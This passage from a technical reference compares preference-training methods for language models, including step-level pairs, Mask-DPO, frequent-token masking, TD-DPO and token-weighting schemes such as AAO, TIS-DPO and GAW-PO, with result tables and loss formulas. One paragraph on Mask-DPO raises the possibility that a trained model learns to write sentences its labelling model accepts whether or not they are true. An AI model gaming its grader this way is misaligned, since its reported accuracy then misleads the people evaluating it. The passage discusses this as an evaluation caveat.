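The mask was the last of four changes to the training of Llama-3.1-8B. The first three were shorter chosen responses, a switch from DPO to conservative DPO (cDPO), which allows for some wrong labels, and an added SFT term on the chosen response.

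| Benchmark | SFT only | Plain DPO | Three changes, no mask | With mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.4 | 86.2 | 86.8 | 87.2 |
| MATH (500 problems) | 51.4 | 41.8 | 48.6 | 51.0 |
| AIME (60 competition problems) | 15.0 | 8.3 | 10.0 | 8.0 |
| Blocksworld (planning) | 12.4 | 2.0 | 8.6 | 12.6 |
| Instruction following in English | 76.6 | 6.3 | 78.9 | 77.2 |

Plain DPO severely damaged performance, largely because the model often wrote at such length that it never gave an answer. With the mask, scores rose on MATH and Blocksworld but fell on AIME and English instruction following. The MATH gain of 2.4 points could be chance, since a score on 500 problems has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Even with the mask, the model did little better on most of these tests than it had before preference training.

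By the net-push rule, the mask shouldn't affect the preference part of this loss at all. With ε as the assumed share of wrong labels, cDPO's loss for a pair is

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log \sigma(\beta\Delta) - \varepsilon \log \sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

The DPO loss depends on the two responses only through the margin Δ, and an identical prefix drops out of Δ, so only the SFT term acts on the prefix, raising its probability. The mask could remove that effect, but *Marco-o1 v2* describes the mask as a change to the DPO loss. If the code applied it only to that loss, the differences in the last two columns come from something else, such as random variation between runs.

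The next table shows where such a mask can matter. Here α is the weight of the SFT term, and *w* is the weight of the rejected tokens in a loss that down-weights only the rejected side.

| Loss | Push on the prefix without the mask | Effect of masking both copies |
|---|---|---|
| DPO or cDPO | 0 | None |
| Length-normalized DPO or SimPO | 1/*T_w* − 1/*T_l* | Removes the push |
| DPO plus an SFT term | α, from the SFT term | None, unless the mask also covers the SFT term |
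| DPO with reduced weights on rejected tokens only | 1 − *w* | Removes the push |

Developers who use length normalization must also decide whether masked tokens count toward the length. For example, if the chosen response has 200 tokens, the rejected one has 100, and they share a masked prefix of 50, leaving out the prefix reduces the divisors to 150 and 50. This doubles the weight of each remaining rejected token.

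*Marco-o1 v2* masks the shared prefix so that its tokens are left out of the loss. This differs from *prefix sharing*, Wang and Hegde's time-saving method, which leaves the loss unchanged. Prefix sharing puts both responses in one sequence and uses a mask only to keep the rejected response's tokens from attending to the chosen response.

Prefix sharing could be especially useful for step-level pairs, which have long prompts and short responses. With a 900-token prompt and two 100-token steps, the model processes 1,100 tokens instead of 2,000.

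### Pairs about a single fact

Factual answers don't divide into steps as neatly, but developers can turn each statement into a separate question. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) do this in *Beyond Under-Alignment* with a method called APEFT. They started with ordinary pairs of biographies that Llama models had written about famous people, and in each pair preferred the one with the larger share of supported facts. ChatGPT then split the biographies into single facts, and the model judged many times whether each fact was true.

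The researchers kept the facts that the model sometimes judged correctly and sometimes incorrectly. They put each fact in a prompt, then used a correct verdict as the chosen response and an incorrect verdict as the rejected one. A true statement can't be in the rejected response unless the fact-check was wrong. But the researchers used these pairs alongside the biography pairs, so any penalties on true statements in rejected biographies remained.

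The control used pairs from trivia questions about famous people instead of the single-fact pairs. The average in the table covers biographies, other long answers, questions with false premises, and short knowledge questions.

| Model and test | Before DPO | Biography pairs | Plus single-fact pairs | Plus trivia pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, average | 58.4 | 62.8 | 65.1 | 63.2 |
| Llama-2-7B, short knowledge questions | 68.1 | 65.1 | 69.6 | 71.6 |
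| Llama-3-8B, average | 78.2 | 72.6 | 76.2 | 72.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, short knowledge questions | 74.3 | 70.2 | 77.3 | 77.9 |

DPO on biographies lowered both models' accuracy on short knowledge questions, and adding single-fact pairs more than reversed the loss. But trivia pairs raised these scores even further, so the recovery didn't depend on facts from the biographies. Practice with short factual judgments may have been enough. Llama-3's average stayed below its starting point.

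### Corrupting a correct answer

Developers can create an error instead of searching for one. *PORT* (Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid, 2024) does this with the human-written solutions in GSM8K's training set. The question and earlier steps form the prompt, the next step is the chosen response, and the same step with its digits replaced at random is the rejected one. In the pen problem, "4 × 2 = 8" might become "7 × 2 = 3". The method skips steps without digits.

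Falcon2-11B scored 54.7% on GSM8K before training, 55.4% after SFT and 58.9% after DPO on these pairs. Using three corrupted versions of each step instead of one raised the score only to 59.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. The method needs no judge model or resampling, but random digits often produce errors that the model would hardly ever make. The squeezing effect is strongest when training penalizes such unlikely text.

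Fodeh and colleagues choose more realistic errors for their structured records. They find which labels the SFT model confuses on held-out data, then swap a correct label for one that the model often mistakes for it. These errors make up 60% of their pairs, and ambiguities that experts identified make up the rest. For mathematics, *Step-Controlled DPO* generates solutions that start to go wrong at a chosen step, so developers know where the error begins.

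### Near-identical pairs can lower both responses

Minimal edits isolate the error, but near-identical pairs are also the most prone to likelihood displacement. Razin and colleagues' CHES filter, which removes pairs with similar representations, could therefore discard many of the pairs these methods create. Fodeh and colleagues describe the same risk in their records, where the gap between the two outputs can widen while low-confidence correct labels lose probability.

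Shorter responses reduce this risk. In the Step-DPO pair about pens, the responses share only "2 =" and "dollars" after the operators differ. A wrong digit near the start of a full solution could have hundreds of shared tokens after it. A pivotal pair has no shared tokens after the difference, but training on single-token pairs can still go wrong, as Razin and colleagues' "No" over "Never" experiment showed.

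Tang (2026), in *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, saw this risk in practice. Tang paired successful and failed customer-service attempts by a Qwen model at the point where their actions diverged, and discarded pairs whose actions were more than 80% similar. Across 16 training configurations, those that made the chosen actions less likely than under the reference model showed severe forgetting, even though their margins were larger. The best configuration raised the average reward from 0.338 to 0.355, but this was measured on the same set of tasks that supplied the training pairs. A growing margin is therefore poor evidence that training on such pairs is going well, and developers should also track the log-probability of the chosen response.

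### The cost of finding the error

Step-level pairs take more work than ordinary ones because someone has to find the first error, and the model then has to produce a correct continuation from just before it. Examples where the model never does this yield no pair. Lai and colleagues got about 10,000 pairs from roughly 75,000 leftover SFT examples and part of another dataset. Tang got 161 pairs from a benchmark of 375 tasks.

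Automatic methods can replace the human or GPT-4 judge. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes searches over trees of possible steps, reward models that score each step, and tests that change a step to see whether the failure disappears. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) used a reward model to label steps for its Step-DPO comparison, basing each label on at least eight sampled completions. All of these methods can identify the wrong step as the error.

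If the judge overlooks the first error and marks a later step, the prompt includes the real mistake. The loss then has no term for that mistake, and the model learns to continue from a false statement. If the judge marks a correct step as wrong, that step becomes the rejected response. The chosen step can also be wrong, because a solution sometimes reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning. Lai and colleagues recommend checking for faulty reasoning by hand or with GPT-4.

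When Lahlou and colleagues had weaker models write the rejected steps, some of those steps were valid. They found it essential to alter the digits in these steps too, but the results were still worse than with corrupted human-written steps. Using three altered steps from Gemma-2B for each chosen step lowered Falcon's score to 51.4%, below its starting point. Differences in wording may explain the drop, because DPO also penalizes harmless words that appear only in the weaker model's steps. Correct steps mislabeled as wrong probably don't explain it, since most steps would be wrong after their digits were altered.

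If the judge marks a correct step as wrong, the mistake can do more harm in a short pair, because the margin is spread over fewer tokens. With 300-token responses and β = 0.1, a pair's effect on the model falls to about a quarter of its initial strength when the margin reaches 20. With 15-token steps and β = 0.4, the value Lai and colleagues used for most of their models, this happens when the margin reaches 5. Spread evenly over both responses, that is a change of about 0.03 per token in the long pair and 0.17 in the short one. Each token of the correct step could therefore lose about five times as much log-probability as it would in the full response.

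Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection in *Full-Step-DPO*: Step-DPO ignores every step except the first wrong one. This protects later correct steps but also leaves later mistakes uncorrected. And because both responses start from the same earlier steps, the pair can't teach the model to choose a different approach from the beginning.

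## Masking correct or uninformative tokens

Step-level pairs protect correct steps by leaving most of the response out of training. Masking keeps both responses whole and removes only selected tokens from the loss. The masked tokens still serve as context for later ones, but the loss doesn't directly raise or lower their probability. Some methods use fact-checking to find sentences that training shouldn't penalize. Others need no truth labels and mask tokens that have little to do with why one response was better, such as punctuation and end markers.

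### How Mask-DPO works

Gu and colleagues designed Mask-DPO for long factual answers. It has four stages:

1. The model that will be trained writes 32 answers to each question.
2. A labelling model checks each sentence against a reference document and gives it one of four labels: no facts, no hallucination, contradictory or unverifiable. The first two count as correct and the last two as incorrect.
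3. The answer with the largest share of correct sentences becomes the chosen response, and the one with the smallest share becomes the rejected response. A filter drops pairs with identical answers, with no correct facts in the chosen response, or with no incorrect facts in the rejected one.
4. The loss includes only the correct sentences of the chosen response and the incorrect sentences of the rejected one.

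Let *C_w* be the set of correct sentences in the chosen response and *E_l* the set of incorrect sentences in the rejected one. With *s* as the shift of a sentence given all the text before it, masked or not, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \sum_{i \in C_w} s(y_w^{(i)}) - \beta \sum_{j \in E_l} s(y_l^{(j)})\right)\right]$$

In the Donne pair, both sentences of the chosen response and two of the three sentences in the rejected response are correct. The mask removes the rejected response's two correct sentences, which leaves 8 of its 25 words in the loss.

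| Words in the rejected response | Plain DPO | Mask-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| "John Donne wrote it in" | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| "the Holy Sonnets" | −1 | −1 |
| "He was Dean of St Paul's." | +1 after the right title, −1 after the wrong one | +1 after the right title, no term after the wrong one |
| The quotation about the continent | −1 | No term |

The loss no longer penalizes the quotation, but it still penalizes correct words inside a false sentence. If the rejected response had said "Donne, who was Dean of St Paul's, wrote it in the Holy Sonnets", the whole sentence would count as incorrect, and the loss would penalize "Dean of St Paul's" along with the wrong book title.

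The labels also affect opening sentences that both responses share, which plain DPO ignores. Mask-DPO keeps a shared opening only in the chosen response if it is true, for a net push of +1, and only in the rejected response if it is false, for a net push of −1. It can therefore train the model against a mistake that both responses make, which comparing them would not reveal.

### Results on Llama

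Gu and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 177 questions about topics absent from the training data. The labelling model counted correct and incorrect sentences across the whole test. FActScore, a separate evaluator, counted individual facts, which are shown here as averages per answer.

| Training | Correct sentences | Incorrect sentences | Share correct | Correct facts (FActScore) | Incorrect facts (FActScore) | Share correct (FActScore) |
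|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 461 | 476 | 49.2% | 5.95 | 21.29 | 19.4% |
| Plain DPO | 446.6 | 206 | 68.4% | 5.71 | 18.98 | 23.4% |
| Mask-DPO | 547.6 | 161.4 | 77.5% | 5.90 | 18.59 | 25.6% |

Plain DPO removed more than half of the incorrect sentences but only about 14 correct ones, so these counts are weak evidence that it suppressed correct content. Mask-DPO produced 101 more correct sentences than plain DPO and about 45 fewer incorrect ones.

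The larger number of correct sentences is weak evidence for the mask, because the count varied widely between similar runs. Sampling temperature controls how varied the training answers are. When Gu and colleagues lowered it from 0.8 to 0.75, the count rose from 548 to 733, while the share of sentences that were correct stayed similar, at 76.0%. The share is steadier, but it also depended on temperature. With training answers sampled at 0.25 and 0.5, Mask-DPO reached 65.3% and 68.0%, no better than plain DPO in the main comparison.

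Mask-DPO's lead over plain DPO was also smaller on FActScore, at 2.1 points instead of 9.1. All three models gave about the same number of correct facts per answer.

The main limit appeared on 183 biography requests, a task that the training data didn't include. The trained model's facts were 39.4% correct according to FActScore, up from 30.3%, but the model improved this share by saying much less. Incorrect facts per answer fell from 31.57 to 15.24, and correct ones fell by more than a quarter, from 16.83 to 12.16.

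Mask-DPO's results on biographies may not be due to the mask, because there is no plain DPO run on the same pairs. The nearest comparison is FactTune, an earlier method that uses DPO without a mask. It kept 15.93 correct facts per answer, and 38.0% of its facts were correct, only slightly below Mask-DPO's share. However, FactTune builds its pairs with FActScore, which may give it an advantage when FActScore is also the evaluation metric.

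Outside factual recall, the trained model gained 1.3 points on GSM8K and 5 on GPQA but lost 5 on MATH and between 1 and 2.5 on two coding tests. Here too, one would have to compare it with a plain DPO run to separate the effect of the mask from the effect of the training as a whole.

### The labelling model and the sampled answers

Gu, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *ANAH-v2*, trained the labelling model that Mask-DPO uses. It has 7 billion parameters and labelled 89.55% of test sentences correctly, against 86.97% for GPT-4. The Mask-DPO experiments used it to select the preference pairs, set the masks and grade the results. A model trained this way could learn to write sentences that the labeller tends to accept, whether or not they are true. Gu and colleagues acknowledge this risk and used FActScore as a check. Mask-DPO scores higher than plain DPO on both evaluators, so the improvement is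 probably real, but the smaller margin on FActScore is the safer estimate of its size.

The choice of labeller mattered about as much as the mask. Plain DPO scored 68.4% on pairs selected by ANAH-v2, while FactTune scored 56.8%, and Gu and colleagues describe the labeller as the main difference between the two. That gap of nearly 12 points is larger than the 9 points the mask added, but it shrinks to less than 1 point under FActScore, which is another reason to be wary when the same model both labels and grades.

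The source of the answers affected their length as well as their accuracy. These are the sentence counts behind the three runs described at the start of this reference:

| Source of the training answers | Correct sentences | Incorrect sentences | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama itself | 547.6 | 161.4 | 77.5% |
| InternLM2-7B | 419.2 | 296.8 | 59.4% |
| Llama, with a reference document for chosen answers only | 877 | 1,347 | 39.4% |

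The run with the reference document produced the most correct sentences and by far the most incorrect ones, at more than 12 sentences per answer instead of 4. Gu and colleagues attribute the errors to the mismatch between the prompts for the two kinds of answer. The model may have learned to write with the detail that a document makes possible, then invented details when it had no document. A mask can't prevent this, because the sentences it keeps in the chosen answers are true, even though the model had no way of knowing them.

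Labels on one subject also affected answers about others. Gu and colleagues split the training topics by their distance from the test topics in Llama's representations. Training on the nearer group gave 73.4% and on the farther group 68.9%, while two random groups differed by only half a point. If correct labels improve answers on related subjects, wrong labels can presumably worsen them.

The labeller has to check well over a million sentences, since there are 8,046 training questions, 32 answers to each and about five sentences per answer. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, object to how much work this takes and use one factuality label per response instead. That takes much less work, but a single label doesn't show which sentences of a rejected response should be protected.

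### Masking formatting tokens

Some masks can be applied without fact-checking. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes masking special formatting tokens in both the chosen and rejected responses. These include headers, which mark who is sending a message and to whom, and termination tokens, which mark the end of a turn. Meta's developers saw models repeat themselves at the end of an answer or stop abruptly when the DPO loss included these tokens. They suspect this happens because the loss tries to both raise and lower the probability of the same token. *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) adopts the mask for termination tokens and gives the same reason.

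By the net-push rule, a header that opens both responses needs no mask. A termination token is different because it follows the full text of each response. Suppose the model gives it a probability of 0.9 after the chosen response and 0.6 after the rejected one. At the model's output, the push on a token is proportional to one minus its probability. The push against stopping is therefore proportional to 0.4 and the push toward it to 0.1, a fourfold difference. If the model represents the two endings similarly, it becomes less likely to stop after either, and it may keep going and repeat itself. If the probabilities were reversed, it would become too likely to stop. The same conflict could therefore cause both symptoms the Llama developers saw.

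### Masking frequent tokens

Saini and colleagues extended the idea to ordinary words in September 2026. Their method counts every token type in the first 4,000 training pairs and masks any type that makes up more than 0.2% of the tokens, in both chosen and rejected responses, throughout training. About 50 types exceed the threshold, mostly function words and formatting. In another large preference dataset, a mask of this size covered over a third of all response tokens.

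This mask reduces noise but does little to protect facts. In the Donne pair, it removes nine of the rejected response's 25 words, including "it", "of" and "the". The words "every man", "piece" and "continent" still receive the full penalty.

Masking can also hide errors. In an audit of the tokens above the threshold, the list for Qwen2.5 contained the digits 0 to 5. If a rejected response gave the publication year of the *Devotions* as 1634 instead of 1624, and the mask included those digits, the loss would have no term for the mistake.

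To find out where the preference signal lies, Saini and colleagues edited responses from HH-RLHF and had an existing reward model, PairRM, choose the better response in each pair. They then compared its choices with the original human labels, which random guessing would match half the time.

| Text shown to the reward model | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|
| Full responses | 67.8% |
| Frequent tokens removed | 61.4% |
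| Same number of random tokens removed | 56.7% |
| Frequent tokens only | 51.7% |

Frequent tokens on their own carry almost no signal, and removing them does less harm than removing random ones. But the test deletes tokens, which makes the text less coherent, while the training mask keeps them as context. A reward model's scores on less coherent text are only indirect evidence about which terms a loss should include.

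Training with the mask raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 50.4% to 53.1% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 49.7% to 52.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It also made the chosen and rejected gradients less similar at every checkpoint Saini and colleagues examined, which should reduce likelihood displacement. They didn't test whether the models kept their factual knowledge.

The gain depended heavily on the threshold. For Llama, masking about 25 token types gave a win rate of 48.2% and masking about 100 gave 42.7%, both below plain DPO. If frequent tokens were just noise, masking the 25 most frequent types should give part of the benefit. A random mask of 50 types scored 50.2%, but most types are rare, so that mask probably removed a tiny fraction of the text. A better control would remove as many tokens as the frequency mask does.

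### Evidence against masking shared tokens

Lowering the weight of shared tokens may work better than masking them. In *TD-DPO*, Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026, a different group from the Step-DPO researchers) trained models to act as therapists in Chinese-language dialogues with autistic children. They wanted to reduce sycophancy, which here means praising a child's wrong answer or following the child off topic. Their main score is the share of 182 test prompts on which GPT-4.1 judged the model's reply not sycophantic.

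In most of TD-DPO's 912 training pairs, the two responses came from small edits to a single reply. TD-DPO finds the stretches of text the two responses share and treats the remaining tokens as differing. By default, it gives shared tokens in the rejected response a weight of 0.5 and differing ones a weight of 2, while all tokens in the chosen response keep a weight of 1.

The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B. Repetition is the share of four-token sequences in the output that duplicate another one.

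| Setting | Net push on a shared opening | Main score | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-DPO, rejected side only | 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 | 92.31 | 0.33% |
| Same weights on both sides | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | 90.11 | 1.41% |
| Shared tokens masked on both sides | 0 − 0 = 0 | 87.91 | 0.45% |
| Plain DPO | 1 − 1 = 0 | 86.81 | 4.13% |
| Same weights, chosen side only | 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 | 80.77 | 5.28% |

Masking shared tokens in both the chosen and rejected responses lowered the main score by 4.4 points compared with TD-DPO and slightly increased repetition. Lai and colleagues conclude that shared tokens are necessary as contextual anchors. However, the masked tokens were still in the model's input. The mask removed the training signal that raises their probability in TD-DPO, which acts like partial SFT on well-formed text. SFT on the chosen responses alone scored only 68.12, so that signal can't account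 for TD-DPO's result without the penalties.

The difference in the main score is also small, at eight of the 182 prompts, and could be due to chance. The two-sided mask did about as well as plain DPO on sycophancy, with roughly a ninth of the repetition. When both sides had the same weight on shared tokens, repetition fell from 4.13% at a weight of 1 to 1.41% at 0.5 and 0.45% at 0. The weight on differing tokens also varied across these runs, but the pattern suggests that shared tokens after the divergence point cause much of the damage under plain DPO.

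The setting that changed token weights only in the chosen response had the lowest score, the most repetition and the largest shift in the probability of shared tokens. It leaves a net downward push on the probability of shared openings.

A two-sided mask is therefore the cautious choice when nobody knows whether the shared text is good, since it neither rewards nor penalizes that text directly. Masking only the rejected side suits text that deserves reinforcement, such as a sentence that passed a fact-check. Even then, removing the penalty completely may lower performance. When Lai and colleagues varied the weights on the rejected side, scores fell as the weight on shared tokens approached zero. All of this evidence comes from replies of about 15 characters, so it may not carry over to long factual answers.

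### Signs of a bad mask

**Wrong labels.** The labeller is 89.55% accurate, so if its errors were independent, a pair of five-sentence answers would have about a two-in-three chance of containing at least one wrong label. Some errors, such as confusing "contradictory" with "unverifiable", wouldn't change the mask. But picking the best and worst of 32 answers favors those that the labeller has misjudged, so developers should check masks by hand in the final pairs rather than in a random sample of answers.

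Mask-DPO can treat a true sentence as incorrect when the reference document doesn't cover it. Suppose the document describes the *Devotions* but never mentions St Paul's. Mask-DPO would then count "He was Dean of St Paul's" as incorrect, drop it from the chosen response and penalize it in the rejected one. Plain DPO would at least raise the sentence's probability after the right title, so masking is worse than not masking in this case. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) uses a safer rule, under which a detail missing from the reference isn't a hallucination if annotators can verify it elsewhere.

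Gu and colleagues expect labels for clauses or phrases to work better than labels for sentences. Even human annotators find these finer labels hard to place. *Enoki* (2026) reports that they often mark a whole phrase containing the error instead of the few words that are wrong, so a finer mask can still penalize correct words.

Masked text can still influence training as context. If the chosen response contains a false sentence, the mask removes that sentence's term from the loss, but the model still learns to write the next true sentence after a false one. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025), a paper on models that describe images, criticizes Mask-DPO for giving this too little attention. In its experiments, the choice of context strongly affected the results even though the loss excluded it.

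The symptoms to look for are repeated phrases and answers that run on or break off. The probability of the termination token is a useful early measure. After a complete reference reply, Lai and colleagues' plain DPO model gave that token a much lower probability than the SFT model did, while TD-DPO stayed close to the SFT model. Perplexity, which is lower when text is more predictable, can mislead. Gu and colleagues take its fall from 44.2 to 34.9 after Mask-DPO as a sign of better writing, but repetitive or generic text can also lower it.

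Choosing pairs by the share of correct sentences rewards caution and can lead to shorter or emptier answers. An answer with two true sentences scores 100%, while one with nine true sentences and one false one scores 90%. Sentences with no facts also count as correct, so filler raises the score.

An example from Gu and colleagues' paper shows the effect. When asked what a hei-tiki is, the original Llama model said that it is a Māori pendant carved from greenstone and traditionally worn by women. The reference document supports both details, but the model mentioned neither after Mask-DPO training. Instead, it referred to Māori heritage three times and ended by saying it hoped the answer had helped.

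Developers should therefore track the number of correct facts per answer as well as the share of stated facts that are correct, and test the model directly on the missing facts. If the trained model still answers correctly when asked what a hei-tiki is made of, it has only stopped including that fact unprompted.

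## Weighting each rejected token

A mask either keeps a token in the loss or removes it, so one wrong label can cancel the whole penalty on an error or leave a correct word with all of it. Token weighting allows values in between. With *s* now as the shift of a single token given the text before it, the margin becomes

$$\Delta_{\text{weighted}} = \sum_{t} a_t\, s(y_{w,t}) - \sum_{t} b_t\, s(y_{l,t})$$

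where *a_t* and *b_t* are the weights of the chosen and rejected tokens. Setting them all to 1 gives plain DPO, and a weight of 0 masks the token. The methods compared here don't check facts. Each one uses some other property of a token to decide how much it should count, so the protection it gives to correct content depends on how closely that property tracks correctness.

### Similar words in the other response

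Ambiguity Awareness Optimization (AAO), the method of Li and colleagues, asks whether a similar token occurs in the other response. It compares tokens by their input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them before the model takes any context into account. Each token's score *S* is its similarity to the closest token in the other response, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. With an upper threshold τ₁ and a lower threshold τ₂, the weight is

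$$\text{weight} = \begin{cases} (1-S)^2 & \text{if } S > \tau_1 \\ 1 & \text{if } \tau_2 \le S \le \tau_1 \\ 1+S & \text{if } S < \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

A small network learns the thresholds during training, and the same rule applies to both responses.

A word that appears in both responses has a score of 1, so its weight is 0. In the Donne pair, AAO removes the shared prefix and "He was Dean of St Paul's" from both sides of the loss. It still penalizes the quotation about the continent, because words like "passage" and "continent" have no close match in the chosen response and keep a weight of 1 or slightly more, just like the wrong title.

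AAO can also miss errors made of words that appear in both responses. Suppose the chosen response dated the *Devotions* to 1624 and the *Holy Sonnets* to 1633, and the rejected response swapped the years. Both years would appear in the chosen response, so the mistake would have a weight of 0. Dutulescu and colleagues make the same objection with an arithmetic example in which a wrong number counts as shared because the correct calculation uses that number elsewhere.

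### Disagreement between two models

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *TIS-DPO*, a different group from the FocalPO researchers, use two contrasting models. One, π⁺, leans toward good responses and the other, π⁻, toward bad ones. The weight depends on *d*, the token's log-probability under π⁺ minus its log-probability under π⁻:

$$\text{weight} = \exp\left(\mu \cdot \text{clamp}(d,\, -0.5,\, 1.5)\right)$$

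The clamp replaces values outside the range −0.5 to 1.5 with the nearest limit. The constant μ is 1 for chosen tokens and −1 for rejected ones. If π⁺ gives a token twice the probability that π⁻ does, its weight is 2 in a chosen response and 0.5 in a rejected one. Weights for rejected tokens range from 0.22 to 1.65, so some receive a larger penalty than under plain DPO.

Liu and colleagues built the contrasting models in three ways. They gave one model opposite instructions (to be harmless or harmful), ran SFT separately on the chosen and rejected responses, or ran DPO once normally and once with the two responses swapped. On a safety dataset, a classifier rated 74.4% of Llama-2-7B's responses safe after plain DPO. TIS-DPO raised this to 75.9% with opposite instructions, 89.6% with SFT and 96.7% with DPO, with almost no change in helpfulness.

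This approach suits safety data because dangerous wording is common in the rejected responses and rare in the chosen ones, so the two models learn to assign it different probabilities. Facts are harder because the two models are trained on the same whole-response labels that caused the problem. Normal DPO on the Donne pair lowers the probability of the quotation about the continent, and swapped DPO raises it. If the models learn this, π⁻ will assign the quotation a higher probability than π⁺ does, and TIS-DPO will increase the penalty on it.

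### Sensitivity and learned masks

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization*, ask how strongly the model's output depends on a token. Their method, TI-DPO, takes the logit of the model's top prediction at the end of the response and computes its gradient with respect to each earlier token's embedding. A token's importance *I_i* is the sum of the absolute values in that gradient. The weight mixes this with a bell curve that favors the middle of the response:

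$$\text{weight}_i = \lambda\, \frac{I_i}{\sum_j I_j} + (1-\lambda)\, \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{i-(T-1)/2}{T/4}\right)^2\right)$$

Here *i* is the token's position, counted from 0, *T* is the length, and λ sets the mix. The curve is meant to correct for models' tendency to neglect the middle of a text.

The importance score has no sign, so it doesn't separate tokens that make a response better from tokens that make it worse, or true statements from false ones. The curve also affects the shared prefix, because the same word sits relatively earlier in a longer response. In the Donne pair, the curve's height at the fifth word, "in", is 0.73 for the 15-word chosen response and 0.44 for the 25-word rejected one, which raises the word's probability. If the chosen response were longer, the curve would lower the prefix's probability, as length normalization does.

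Christopoulou, Cardenas and colleagues (2024), in *SparsePO*, let training decide which tokens to keep. A small network reads the reference model's hidden state *h* at each layer *l* and computes

$$m^{(l)} = \text{ReLU}\left(h^{(l)} \cdot u^{(l)} + c^{(l)}\right), \qquad m = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_l v_l\, m^{(l)}\right)$$

Training fits *u*, *c* and *v* along with the model. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so a token can drop out of the loss. The mask *m* multiplies the token's shift. The same mask or a separate one multiplies a second term that keeps the model's predictions close to the reference model's.

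In a test on film reviews, the mask on the shifts removed about 80% of tokens at first and as few as 20% later. It removed fewer tokens from code, where Christopoulou and colleagues suggest that almost any token can determine whether a program runs. But the network learns only from the preference loss, which rewards it for keeping tokens that help separate chosen from rejected responses. A true quotation that appears only in rejected responses can help separate them just as well as an error can.

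In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prompt the model to judge the two responses against each other, then weight each token by how much attention it receives. The method needs only two extra forward passes per pair, and it improved results on three chat benchmarks.

### Conflict with the chosen response

GAW-PO, which Dutulescu and colleagues introduced in October 2026, checks whether penalizing a rejected token would also make the chosen response less likely. It does this by taking the dot product of the token's gradient and the chosen response's gradient, which measures the interaction behind likelihood displacement separately for each token.

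The method has five stages:

1. Attach a probe to the SFT model. The probe is a set of about 160 million parameters that captures the main directions of the model's weight matrices. It serves only to measure gradients, since computing them for all 7 billion parameters would cost too much.
2. Compute a *pair direction* from the chosen response. This is the sum of its tokens' gradients, each divided by 2(1 − *p*), where *p* is the token's probability. Without the division, a few surprising tokens would dominate the sum.
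3. Average the pair directions over all pairs to get a *dataset direction*, which represents what chosen responses have in common.
4. Take the dot product of each rejected token's gradient with both directions and keep the larger result.
5. Convert the results to weights and run DPO with those weights fixed. All chosen tokens keep a weight of 1.

With *g_t* as the gradient of rejected token *t*, the score and weight are

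$$\text{score}_t = \max\left(g_t \cdot g_{\text{pair}},\; g_t \cdot g_{\text{data}}\right), \qquad b_t = \sigma\left(-\frac{\text{score}_t}{\max_{k} |\text{score}_k|}\right)$$

The maximum in the denominator is the largest absolute score in the same rejected response. The following example uses invented gradients with two components, a pair direction of (2, 1) and a dataset direction of (1, 1):

| Rejected token | Gradient | Dot product with pair direction | Dot product with dataset direction | Score divided by 4 | Weight |
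|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Donne" | (1.5, 1) | 4 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.27 |
| "Dean" | (1, 1) | 3 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| "continent" | (−0.5, 1) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.47 |
| "Holy" | (−1, −1) | −3 | −2 | −0.5 | 0.62 |

"Donne" and "Dean" support the chosen response, so they get the smallest penalties. "Holy" conflicts with it and gets the largest penalty. "Continent" is nearly unrelated to either direction and gets a penalty close to 0.5.

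The weights are a mild correction. Each score lies between −1 and 1 after the division, so the most heavily penalized token can have at most about 2.7 times the weight of the most protected one. A true statement with no connection to the chosen response still gets about half of DPO's usual penalty, roughly the same as if every rejected token had the same reduced weight. The dataset direction could protect such statements when other chosen responses support their content, but it determined the score of only 21% of tokens.

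In one of Dutulescu and colleagues' examples, a rejected response classified two compounds as "strongly basic (acidic)": osmium tetroxide, which is acidic, and aluminium oxide, which can act as an acid or a base. The token "acid" had a low weight for osmium tetroxide, where it was right, and a high weight for aluminium oxide, where it was wrong. In another response, a forbidden code marker had a higher weight when it opened a block than when it closed it. These examples show that the weights can respond to context, which AAO's weights can't, but three selected responses don't show how often they do so correctly.

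Computing the weights took about 63 GPU-hours for 209,000 pairs, compared with about 40 for a training run. The researchers used a form of differentiation that gives the dot products for all tokens in a response in a single pass, which is much faster than computing and storing every token's gradient separately. They can reuse the weights in later runs on the same data. TIS-DPO's best version needs two extra DPO models, which would take about 80 GPU-hours to train in this setting. AAO added 0.4% to training time in Li and colleagues' test.

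The weights also come from the model as it was before training, so they may become less reliable as the model changes. GAW-PO got its best results in the runs that allow the model to change the most.

By the net-push rule, these methods also treat a shared prefix differently:

| Method | Question about the token | Responses it reweights | Direct push on a shared prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAO | Does a similar token occur in the other response? | Both | None from the weights; up from an added term |
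| TIS-DPO | Do two contrasting models disagree about it? | Both | Up if π⁺ finds it more likely, down if π⁻ does |
| TI-DPO | Is the output sensitive to it? | Both | Up or down, depending partly on length |
| SparsePO | Does a learned mask keep it? | Both | None, because both copies have the same mask |
| GAW-PO | Would penalizing it work against the chosen response? | Rejected only | Up |

### GAW-PO's lead over DPO

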